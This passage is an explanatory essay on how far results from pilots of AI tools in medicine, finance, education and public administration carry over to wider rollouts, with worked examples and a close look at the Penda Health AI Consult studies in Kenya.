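# Judging from pilots whether AI is ready for medicine, finance, education and public administration

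## What a pilot is, and what a rollout decision assumes

A pilot is a limited live use of a system, at chosen sites and for a set time, meant to inform a decision about wider use. A hospital might try software that reads chest X-rays in one department for three months. A bank might let one team score loan applications with a new model, a school might give one year group an AI tutor, and a benefits office might give some caseworkers a tool that drafts letters. If the results look good, a rollout may follow, which extends the system to new sites, users or purposes. The target population is the people and sites that the rollout will reach. A result transfers if it holds in the new place to a stated degree. If a tool saved ten minutes a case in the pilot and saves four at the next office, the result has transferred for a buyer who needed to save three minutes, but not for one who needed eight.

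People use the word "pilot" loosely. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, Jowell (2003) reserved it for rigorous early evaluation of a policy before national rollout, while officials can still adjust the policy. Many of the government's pilots did not meet that definition, because nobody had evaluated them or because the decision came before the evaluators reported. In *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) found that medical researchers used the word both for preparation for a large trial and for small, often opportunistic trials of whether a treatment works. A decision-maker can therefore learn very little from the name alone about what a pilot measured.

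### What different tests can show

A benchmark test measures how well a system does on a fixed set of stored examples with known answers. It is cheap and repeatable, but nobody acts on the output, and the examples have no missing information. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on assessing medical AI, lists what clinical work adds, including time pressure, missing information and interruptions, and warns that offline results can substantially overstate reliability in use.

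A silent run comes closer to real work. The system processes live cases, but nobody who acts on those cases sees its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, where a model predicted on admission how long each heart patient would stay. Over six months, the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians, and then compared them with the actual stays. Because clinicians don't see the predictions in such a run, errors put no patient at risk, but the run also cannot show how clinicians would respond to the predictions.

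Eldridge and colleagues define a feasibility study as one done to find out whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it, and if so how. They treat a pilot study as a feasibility study that runs a future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. The emphasis is on process, so a feasibility study of an AI tutor might show that pupils can log in and that teachers find time for it, without showing whether anyone learns more.

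In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or sites get the system. The groups then differ systematically only in that respect, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce is evidence that the system caused it. A pilot can include random assignment. One that only compares this spring with last spring cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in that year. But researchers often make the conditions in a trial tidier than those in practice. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in the standard textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, warn policy analysts against standardising treatment if doing so makes research conditions unlike practice conditions. A pragmatic trial addresses this problem by running under ordinary working conditions, with ordinary staff and patients or clients.

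*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) arranges most of these tests into a sequence for medical AI: stored data, silent run, small-scale live use, large comparative trial, and surveillance once the system is on the market. A pilot of the kind discussed here belongs to the small-scale live stage. It can reveal safety problems and difficulties people have working with the system, but it is usually too small to establish whether outcomes improve. The rollout will produce better evidence than any of these tests, but only after the organisation has committed itself.

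### Reading an accuracy figure

Pilot reports rely on a few measures of accuracy, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a model screens 1,000 cases, of which 100 are true cases, such as patients with the disease or fraudulent claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half the flags are therefore false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

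At a site where only 20 people in 1,000 have the condition, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 people who have it and 98 who don't. Its PPV would drop to 14%, so only one alarm in seven would be correct, compared with roughly one in two at the pilot site.

Most models give each case a score, and someone chooses the score above which a case is flagged. AUROC, which medical papers also call the c-statistic, does not depend on that choice. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 90,000 such pairs (100 × 900). The model ranked 64,800 of them correctly, flagging the true case and passing the non-case, and did the reverse in 1,800. In the other 23,400 it flagged both or neither, so their order depends on the scores themselves, and the AUROC could be anything from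 0.72 to 0.98. AUROC stays the same when the condition becomes rarer, so it does not reflect the fall in PPV.

A model is well calibrated if events it predicts at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can worsen while AUROC holds steady. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, evaluated on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Over those years its AUROC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would not have seen that the model was overestimating risk by a growing margin.

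### Where a finding may fail to travel

Internal validity is about whether the system caused the difference that evaluators saw in the pilot. External validity is about how far that finding holds for other people, places, versions, outcomes and times. Shadish and colleagues describe most experiments as "highly localized and particularistic", but readers of those experiments nearly always want to know about other places. The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided a study into units, treatments, observations and settings, meaning roughly who took part, what they received, what the researchers measured, and where. Shadish and colleagues kept these categories and sometimes counted time separately, because it applies to all four.

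A tool may work less well on people unlike those it was built for. Doctors use the Wells score to judge whether a patient has deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein. Its developers built it for outpatients. It did only slightly better than chance among patients already in hospital, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

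The setting can affect a model's measured performance in ways that nobody intended. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that reached an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight and other traits, the figure fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from how that hospital system handled its patients.

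The treatment in an AI pilot includes the version, the instructions, the training and any vendor staff on hand to help, as well as the model itself. Shadish and colleagues describe a similar case from cancer research. In the late 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that the drug endostatin shrank tumours. Other respected laboratories could not repeat the result, even with drugs shipped from Boston. They succeeded only after scientists visited Folkman's laboratory and learned how to make, store and inject the drug, because the written description had left out part of the treatment.

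Pilot results can mislead when the pilot measures a proxy outcome, such as time saved, because it is easier to measure than the outcome that matters. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites the use of health spending as a measure of health need. Low spending on patients with poorer access to care may mean only that they could not get treatment.

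Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) point out in *External Validity* that the target of any inference lies in the future, which no study can check in advance. They also note that dimensions such as time and outcome measure interact. A finding might hold when either the year or the outcome measure changes, but fail when both do. This is a problem for rollouts, which tend to change several things together.

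Some of these differences appear as dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Vasey and colleagues warn that even small shifts can alter clinical performance significantly. The usual precaution is local validation, which means testing a system on a site's own recent data before relying on it there. Between-site variation, which is how much the true effect differs from site to site apart from chance, is harder to measure because it cannot be estimated from a pilot at one site.

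### The four links

A decision to roll out a predictive system relies on four claims, each of which needs the ones before it:

1. The model is accurate on local data.
2. People use it as intended.
3. Its use changes the outcome that matters.
4. The effect survives expansion.

A decision to roll out tools that write or tutor relies on the same chain of assumptions, with the quality of their answers in place of predictive accuracy. Someone who is 80% sure of each assumption, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% sure of all four.

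A pilot may test one link and leave the rest assumed. The silent run at Great Ormond Street tested accuracy, but not whether clinicians would plan beds around the predictions or whether patients would be better off if they did. Silent runs do not always test accuracy thoroughly, either. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on the spot found to be true, and there was comparatively little discussion of how people would work with the system.

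People most often take for granted that an accurate model will improve outcomes. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a model may forecast outcomes well without showing that acting on its forecasts improves them. A school that correctly identifies the pupils who will fail has gained little if it has no help to offer them. Tests of whether using a model improves outcomes are rare even in medicine. Of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, only three had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). That count came from a search of trial registers and publications, so it would have missed unpublished work, but only a great deal of such work would change the conclusion that these tests are rare.

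Success at one link can also make another look worse. If a model identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them successfully, fewer will fall ill than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues note that the model's forecasts may then look wrong because it helped doctors prevent illness.

Of the assumptions behind a rollout, a pilot is least able to test the assumption that its results will hold at new sites. Even a flawless randomised trial establishes an effect only at the sites where it was run. Expecting the same effect elsewhere requires an argument about what those sites have in common with the new ones.

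### Two ways to misread a pilot

A pilot result describes how a system performed in one setting and should not be treated as a property of the system itself. The bare statement "The model has a sensitivity of 80%" is incomplete because it omits the hospital, the patients, the staff, the model version and the months in which the sensitivity was measured. Van Calster and colleagues call a single external validation "only a snapshot" and therefore reject the phrase "validated model" altogether.

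One remedy is to write the claim out in full. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template. For an invented trial, the claim might read: "Over twelve weeks, access to the drafting tool cut the time caseworkers at two benefits offices spent on each letter by four minutes (95% confidence interval one to seven), compared with colleagues who did not have it. Any claim about other offices requires additional evidence."

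The opposite error is to dismiss a pilot whose results do transfer. Every new site differs from the pilot in many ways, so anyone who wants to reject a result can find a difference to point at, but most differences are harmless. Shadish and colleagues observe that scientists routinely generalise without random samples, partly by working out which differences are irrelevant and partly by understanding why an effect occurs. A result can also be useful without holding everywhere. Findley and colleagues are content with a study that applies to two other countries, provided its authors say so. Even Van Calster and colleagues accept that when a model has performed consistently well in tens of varied locations, this gives reassurance about the next one, though no guarantee.

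Waiting has drawbacks too. Shadish and colleagues reprint a letter to the *New York Times* about school reform, whose writer complained that postponing change until researchers approach certainty is itself "a value judgment in favor of the status quo". That seems right, and it means that sceptics have to justify their position as well as enthusiasts. Someone who objects to a pilot should name a difference and say which link it would break. It isn't enough that the next school is in another town, but if the tutor's benefit came from homework, it is a good objection that the school's pupils have no laptops at home.

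## How often good pilot results fail to carry over

Nobody knows how often good results from AI pilots fail to carry over. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of pilots that went well, and no sector keeps a register from which to count them. Many partial figures exist, but people tend to quote them as if they measured the same thing. Some count models that became less accurate at a new site. Others measure how far the benefit to patients, pupils or the public shrank. The best-known figures count projects that organisations abandoned or that made no financial return.

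Accuracy, benefit at scale and abandonment are separate measures, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others. A hospital may drop an accurate and helpful tool because connecting it to the records system costs too much, while a benefits office may keep a useless one for years. The evidence on accuracy is the best, and nearly all of it is medical. The evidence on benefit at scale comes mostly from programmes without AI. Abandonment figures get the most press coverage but are the least relevant to whether pilot results carry over.

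### Accuracy at new sites

In external validation, researchers test whether a model's performance carries over by running it on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to its development, then comparing the result with what the developers got on their own data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected such comparisons for algorithms that make diagnoses from medical images, using studies from January 2015 to April 2021. Of 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on the outside data. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of them, and by at least 0.10 for 21 of those 42.

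The figure of 81% for algorithms that did worse at another hospital includes even tiny falls. If moving made no difference, chance alone would make about half look worse. The sizes of the changes are more useful. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 46.5% of the algorithms changed little and just under 5% improved by 0.05 or more. Out of every twenty, roughly nine held steady, ten got noticeably worse (five of them badly) and one got better. A buyer would like to know in advance which group an algorithm will be in, but Yu and colleagues found no characteristic of the studies that went with a larger or smaller fall.

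Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered much the same field for 2015 to 2019 and found a smaller drop. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Sixty of the 77 lost 10% or less. Kelly and colleagues suspected that researchers were publishing their successes and leaving other results unpublished, because so many studies reported high scores in both internal and external tests.

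Models that use patient records instead of images show a similar pattern. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) reviewed papers up to December 2023 on models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at new hospitals, which would take a model from 0.85 to about 0.81. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

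A modest average fall in AUROC is weak evidence that a tool will still be useful. The same review describes a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which AUROC also fell only mildly at a new hospital. The organisers used a second measure to score whether predictions came at a useful time, from twelve hours before onset to three hours after. On that measure, the predictions at the new hospital were worse than making none at all.

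All three reviews are now out of date. They describe models from roughly 2015 to 2023, and none of them covers the tools that draft letters or answer questions, which many organisations now want to pilot. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 include newer papers on predictive models, and their results are similar. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), all six models did somewhat worse on independent data. The largest drops were often in specificity, so staff at a new site would mostly notice extra false alarms.

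Models differ widely in how well their results carry over, so the average drop is often a poor guide to individual models. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists results for several. A brain-scan model went from 96.4% accuracy on its original data to 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu. A speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model scored about 82% on its original data and between 38% and 65% on languages absent from its training data.

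Meta-analysts measure this variety with a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should usually fall. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.926 across 22 studies of models that predict sepsis more than four hours ahead, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.685 to 0.986. A hospital that bought such a model based on the average could get one that performs almost perfectly or one that is mediocre. Epic's commercial sepsis score did much worse than expected when independent researchers evaluated it.

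A review can report similar average performance on internal and external data even if every model does worse on external data. This can happen if the two averages come from different sets of models and researchers mostly choose their better models for external testing. Two reviews that seem to show no loss do average different sets of models. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (2025) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.839 on internal data, from 25 studies, and 0.830 on external data, from eight. *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* (2025) reports 0.83 on internal data and 0.87 on external data, but only six of its 30 studies validated their models both ways.

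Few models are tested on outside data. The intensive-care review found such tests in 84 of 572 studies, and 70 of those 84 relied at least partly on two public American datasets, so "a new hospital" often meant the other of these two datasets. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), which covers sepsis in intensive care, 27 of 75 studies had external validation, and only three had evidence from patients followed forward in time. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) puts the share with external validation at 18.8% and suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more likely to seek it, in which case the published drops in performance would be smaller than the typical drop.

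The drops in performance that the reviews report may also be too large for judging a pilot. The reviews compare results on the developers' own data with results elsewhere, and part of the drop comes from overfitting, which means that the model has learned quirks of the original data that exist nowhere else. If a finished product is piloted at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, the pilot result already reflects that loss, so the drop from there to a second hospital could well be smaller. But if the vendor tuned the model to the pilot site, the pilot result is comparable to one on the developers' own data, and the reviews are a fair guide to what comes next.

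### Benefit at larger scale

Most published trials of medical AI report positive results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) found a benefit on the main outcome in 40 of 54 randomised trials (74%). *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026) summarises an earlier review by Lam and colleagues, which found positive results in 77% of 39 trials.

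These figures don't show how often good results carry over. Well over half of the trials in Lam's review took place at a single centre, so they are mostly first results, which may not carry over to other places. Several of the 40 successes also rested on intermediate outcomes, such as whether patients engaged with the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) concludes that these systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that there is considerably less evidence that they change what happens to patients. Calculating a transfer rate would require testing the same tools again elsewhere after a good first result. Such repeat tests exist for a few products, including software that points out polyps during colonoscopy, but not for medical AI as a whole.

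No such figure exists for AI in public administration, education or finance. But these fields have good studies of what happened when other promising ideas were tried on more people or tested on later data. These are analogies to AI, some closer than others.

The best evidence comes from government trials of nudges. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation puts a choice to people, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, with no ban and no significant financial incentive. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for federal agencies and city governments. It compares 126 of the units' randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. In the journal trials, the average nudge got an extra 8.7 people in every hundred to do what the organisation wanted, such as getting a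 vaccination or joining a savings plan, compared with an extra 1.4 in the government trials.

Most of that gap existed before anyone scaled anything up. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be published, and that without this selection the journal average would have been 3.9 points. Small trials made the distortion worse. A typical group in the journal trials had 484 people, and the smallest effect such a trial could reliably detect was 6.3 points. That implies an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach that threshold only by luck, and its published effect would then be at least three times its true size.

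Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. The journal trials, for instance, involved more face-to-face contact and covered different policy areas. The government trials did not repeat the journal ones, so the study is not evidence that any particular nudge lost its effect. The government results were still worthwhile, because an extra 1.4 people in a hundred is a good return on a letter that costs almost nothing to reword. People who ran such programmes forecast the government result more accurately than academics did. Their median prediction was 1.95 points, compared with 4.0 for academics, which is a good reason to ask caseworkers what they expect before believing a pilot.

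*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials of tutoring from 1967 to 2023. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. Effects were smaller among large programmes of the kind an American school district might run, judged by standardised tests that the researchers had not written. Programmes for 400 to 999 pupils had an effect of 0.21, and those for 1,000 or more had an effect of 0.16, which lifts the same pupil to about the 56th percentile. A Nashville programme with nearly 7,000 pupils, which Kraft also studied, produced modest gains in reading and none in maths, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

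Selective publication explains less of the drop for tutoring than for nudges. Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. They also found that large programmes differed from small ones in ways such as the number of pupils per tutor, and that recent programmes often delivered tutoring less well as they grew. So some of the benefit was probably real but was lost as programmes expanded. This is more hopeful than if the benefit had never existed, because schools can do something about it. Programmes that kept to a set of recommended design features lost less of the benefit.

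All of these trials involved human tutors, and Kraft and colleagues excluded software used on its own. AI tutoring might keep more of its benefit as it expands, because districts wouldn't have to recruit more tutors. But it still depends on pupils turning up and teachers making time, and large programmes tend to struggle with both.

Finance offers a looser analogy, because a backtest, which simulates how a trading strategy would have done on past prices, is closer to a benchmark than to a pilot. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients and that had both a backtest and a live record. They compared Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's excess return by how much that return fluctuates. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio once it went live. Only 18 of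 the 215 matched or beat their backtests, and the most complex strategies lost the most.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, examined 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform where people wrote and tested them. They compared each algorithm's backtest with its performance on later market data, which is not quite the same as trading with real money. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, so it was nearly useless for predicting which algorithms would do well.

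| | Early result | Later or larger result | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges (DellaVigna and Linos) | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 16% |
| Tutoring, 1,000 or more pupils (Kraft and colleagues) | 0.42 SD | 0.16 SD | 38% |
| Bank trading strategies (Suhonen and colleagues) | Backtest Sharpe ratio | Live Sharpe ratio | 27% (median) |

In the fields where somebody went back and checked, the typical early result was well over twice what people got later. That is only a rough guide, and averaging the last column wouldn't give a reliable figure for an AI pilot, because the three rows compare different things. Prices also respond to traders in a way that tumours and benefit claims don't respond to software, and neither finance study looked at the credit or fraud models that a bank is most likely to pilot.

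### The 95% and the 30%

The most quoted figure about AI pilots is a 95% failure rate. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and spread through a Fortune article. Estrada (2025) wrote there that about 5% of pilot programmes "achieve rapid revenue acceleration", while most had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Even as Fortune reported it, the figure measures financial returns. A pilot that made caseworkers' letters clearer or saved each nurse ten minutes a day, without changing the accounts, would count among the 95%.

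The report's own numbers, which Wiblin (2026) went through in a podcast episode, don't support the figure. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The failures in the headline figure therefore include the 80% that had never run a pilot of this kind. Among those that had, about a quarter succeeded. A tool counted as a success only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so one that broke even did not count.

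Wiblin calls a success rate of a quarter very impressive, given that bar and the weak models of 2024. But that figure is no more reliable than the 95%. By his reading, the figures seem to come from 52 interviews, which would mean about ten organisations with a pilot and two or three successes, so the true success rate could be below 10% or above 50%. He also points out that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of AI agent technology the report recommends as a remedy. He concludes that the study is too weak to teach anyone much about AI. That seems right, and it applies to optimistic readings of the study as well as pessimistic ones.

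The other popular number, that only 30% of healthcare AI pilots reach production, is better supported. Guerra and Kraus surveyed more than 400 leaders at hospitals, insurers and drug companies for the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, which published the results in April 2025 as *The Healthcare AI Adoption Index*. Respondents said 30% of their completed proofs of concept had gone into production. At large healthcare providers, the figure was 46%.

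This figure counts what organisations did with their projects after testing them. The main obstacles that executives named were security, costly integration, a lack of in-house expertise and unprepared data. None of these means that a tool worked in one place and failed in another. A tool would count as a success if the one department that tested it put it into daily use, even if nobody had tried it anywhere else. Some of the remaining 70% may be pilots that were useful because they showed that a tool was not worth buying. Bessemer, which invests in start-ups, ran the survey with Amazon's cloud business and the consultancy Bain. All three stand to gain from customers who want help getting past the pilot stage.

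Figures from other surveys differ, mostly because the questions differ. CIO Dive (2025) reported that the average organisation in an S&P Global survey scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production, so at most 54% reached it. Deloitte found that only a quarter of respondents had moved 40% or more of their pilots into production. Bain reports that the share moving into production has been rising for most types of use. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, November 2026) described a Google Cloud report in which nearly 60% of healthcare executives had run into integration and deployment problems.

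A survey by Gartner (2026) found that 28% of AI projects in companies' IT infrastructure and operations fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, while 20% failed outright. About half fell in between, so the failure rate depends heavily on whether these projects count as failures. A journalist could truthfully report that 72% of projects fall short or that 80% avoid failure.

None of these surveys followed a good pilot result to a second site and measured it again, though this can be done. The two nudge units logged all their trials from 2015 on, whatever the result, and 87% of those trials had never appeared in a working paper or journal. Without that log, the 8.7 figure from published trials would still be the only estimate of how well nudges work. A hospital group or government department that kept a similar log of its AI pilots would soon know more about how often its own good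 results carry over than it could learn from any of these surveys.

### Discounting a pilot result

A decision-maker can allow for all this by taking a weighted average of the pilot's result and the past results of similar rollouts, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

Take an invented case. A pilot of a drafting tool at a benefits office raises the share of claims that staff settle on time by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. (The standard error measures how far chance could plausibly have moved the result.) Similar tools in similar offices have produced an average gain of 2 points after rollout, and their true effects have a spread, or standard deviation, of 3 around that average. The weight on the pilot is the square of the spread, divided by the sum of the squares of the spread and the standard error:

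9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.5

The pilot and the record get equal weight, so the best estimate is 5 points, halfway between the pilot's 8 and the record's 2. If the office needs a gain of 6 points to justify the cost, the chance of getting it is 75% based on the pilot alone, but about 32% once the record is included.

The answer depends on the inputs, as it should:

| Change to the example | Weight on the pilot | Best estimate |
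|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Larger pilot, standard error of 1 | 90% | 7.4 points |
| Smaller pilot, standard error of 6 | 20% | 3.2 points |
| Similar rollouts average 0 | 50% | 4.0 points |
| The tool's true effect also varies between offices, with a spread of 3 | 33% | 4.0 points |

The last row, which people tend to forget, allows for variation between sites. The basic calculation leaves this variation out, and a bigger pilot at the same site can't reduce it.

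Picking the best of several pilots makes luck a larger part of the result. If an organisation ran ten pilots of this size on ten tools that did nothing, the best of them would show a gain of 4.6 points on average. The discount already corrects for this if the average of 2 comes from all tools of the kind, including those that don't work. It doesn't correct for a vendor trying ten versions or ten outcome measures in the same pilot and reporting the best one, because the standard error then understates how much luck could have affected the result. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of such attempts is enough to produce an excellent backtest, and says that analysts rarely disclose how many they made. Buyers should ask for that number. The discount also can't correct for a bad comparison, such as one that attributes to the tool an improvement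 that would have happened anyway.

The weakest input is the average for similar rollouts, because nobody has compiled one for most AI tools. A buyer can ask the vendor for results from every customer, not just those in its brochure, or check how the results of the organisation's own past software projects compared with their pilots. If neither is available, the buyer can reasonably try several values and see whether the decision changes. In the example, an office that needs a gain of 3 points would go ahead based on the best estimate in every row of the table, while one that needs 6 would go ahead only after the larger pilot.

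## Comparing the pilot with the planned rollout, item by item

The first step in judging a pilot is to write down what the evaluators tested beside what the organisation now plans to do. Eight items cover most of what matters:

| Item | What to write for the pilot, and again for the rollout |
|---|---|
| System version | The model, its release date, its instructions and the software around it |
| Users | Who operates the system, and with what training and help |
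| People affected | Which patients, customers, pupils or claimants |
| Workflow | When the output appears and what people do with it |
| Supervision | Who checks the output before it takes effect, and who looks for errors afterwards |
| Comparison group | What happened, or would happen, without the system |
| Outcome | What the evaluators measured, and what the rollout is meant to achieve |
| Duration | How long people used the system, and how long anyone tracked the results |

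Wherever the pilot and rollout columns differ, the rollout depends on an assumption. If volunteers used the tool in the pilot but all staff will use it in the rollout, the organisation is assuming that reluctant staff will get the same results as keen ones. It can test that assumption, change the rollout to match the pilot (for instance, by offering the tool only to volunteers), or stop counting on the benefit that depended on the assumption.

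The pilot column should come from the evaluators' account of their methods, because titles and press releases often leave out important details. The rollout column can be harder to fill in. If nobody knows who will check the system's output after the rollout, the plan is too vague to judge whether the pilot supports it.

### Two studies of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Software called AI Consult checks the officers' notes. Each time an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and then shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, which the officer must acknowledge but need not follow.

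*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven weeks of the study, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

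*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinical officers had the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

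Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 favours the tool. Documentation improved, as it had in the 2025 study, with expert reviewers more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children.

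### Why the raw and adjusted figures point different ways

The raw percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, while the adjusted odds ratio makes it look helpful. This may be because the study randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 of the patients in the analysis saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with a larger share of its patients there will have a higher failure rate, even if the tool has no effect.

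An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most patients in the tool's group came from the clinic where failures are common.

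The adjusted figure in the Penda trial comes from a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, which makes it a better estimate than the raw comparison. It still deserves less trust than a result whose raw and adjusted figures agree, because only 196 patients had a treatment failure and the answer depends on how well the model handles the imbalance. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates don't independently confirm the result.

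### Why the trial does not show zero benefit

The result isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tool does nothing. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so the data are compatible with a useful effect as well as with none. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. The trial does make it unlikely that the tool halves the failure rate, which is the effect the designers had planned to detect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

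Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If all of them were like the visits in the trial, five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year. The language model costs about four cents a patient, or roughly $8 for each failure avoided, before counting software and staff time. A manager at Penda could reasonably keep the tool, while admitting that the benefit to patients is likely but not yet established.

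### Good notes and good care

Doctors' ratings of notes are a proxy for patients' health. Evaluators often have to use a proxy. In the Penda trial, only 31 patients died or went into hospital, far too few to show whether the tool made a difference. But a proxy can improve while the real outcome stays the same or gets worse, and the Penda studies illustrate several ways this can happen.

A tool can improve the proxy without improving care. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, and the doctors in the 2025 study judged care from the notes. By the end of that study, a typical note ran to about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers, the doctors could mistake the omission for an error in care. A prompt to record the answers would prevent that mistake without changing the patient's care. This probably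 doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the doctors also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

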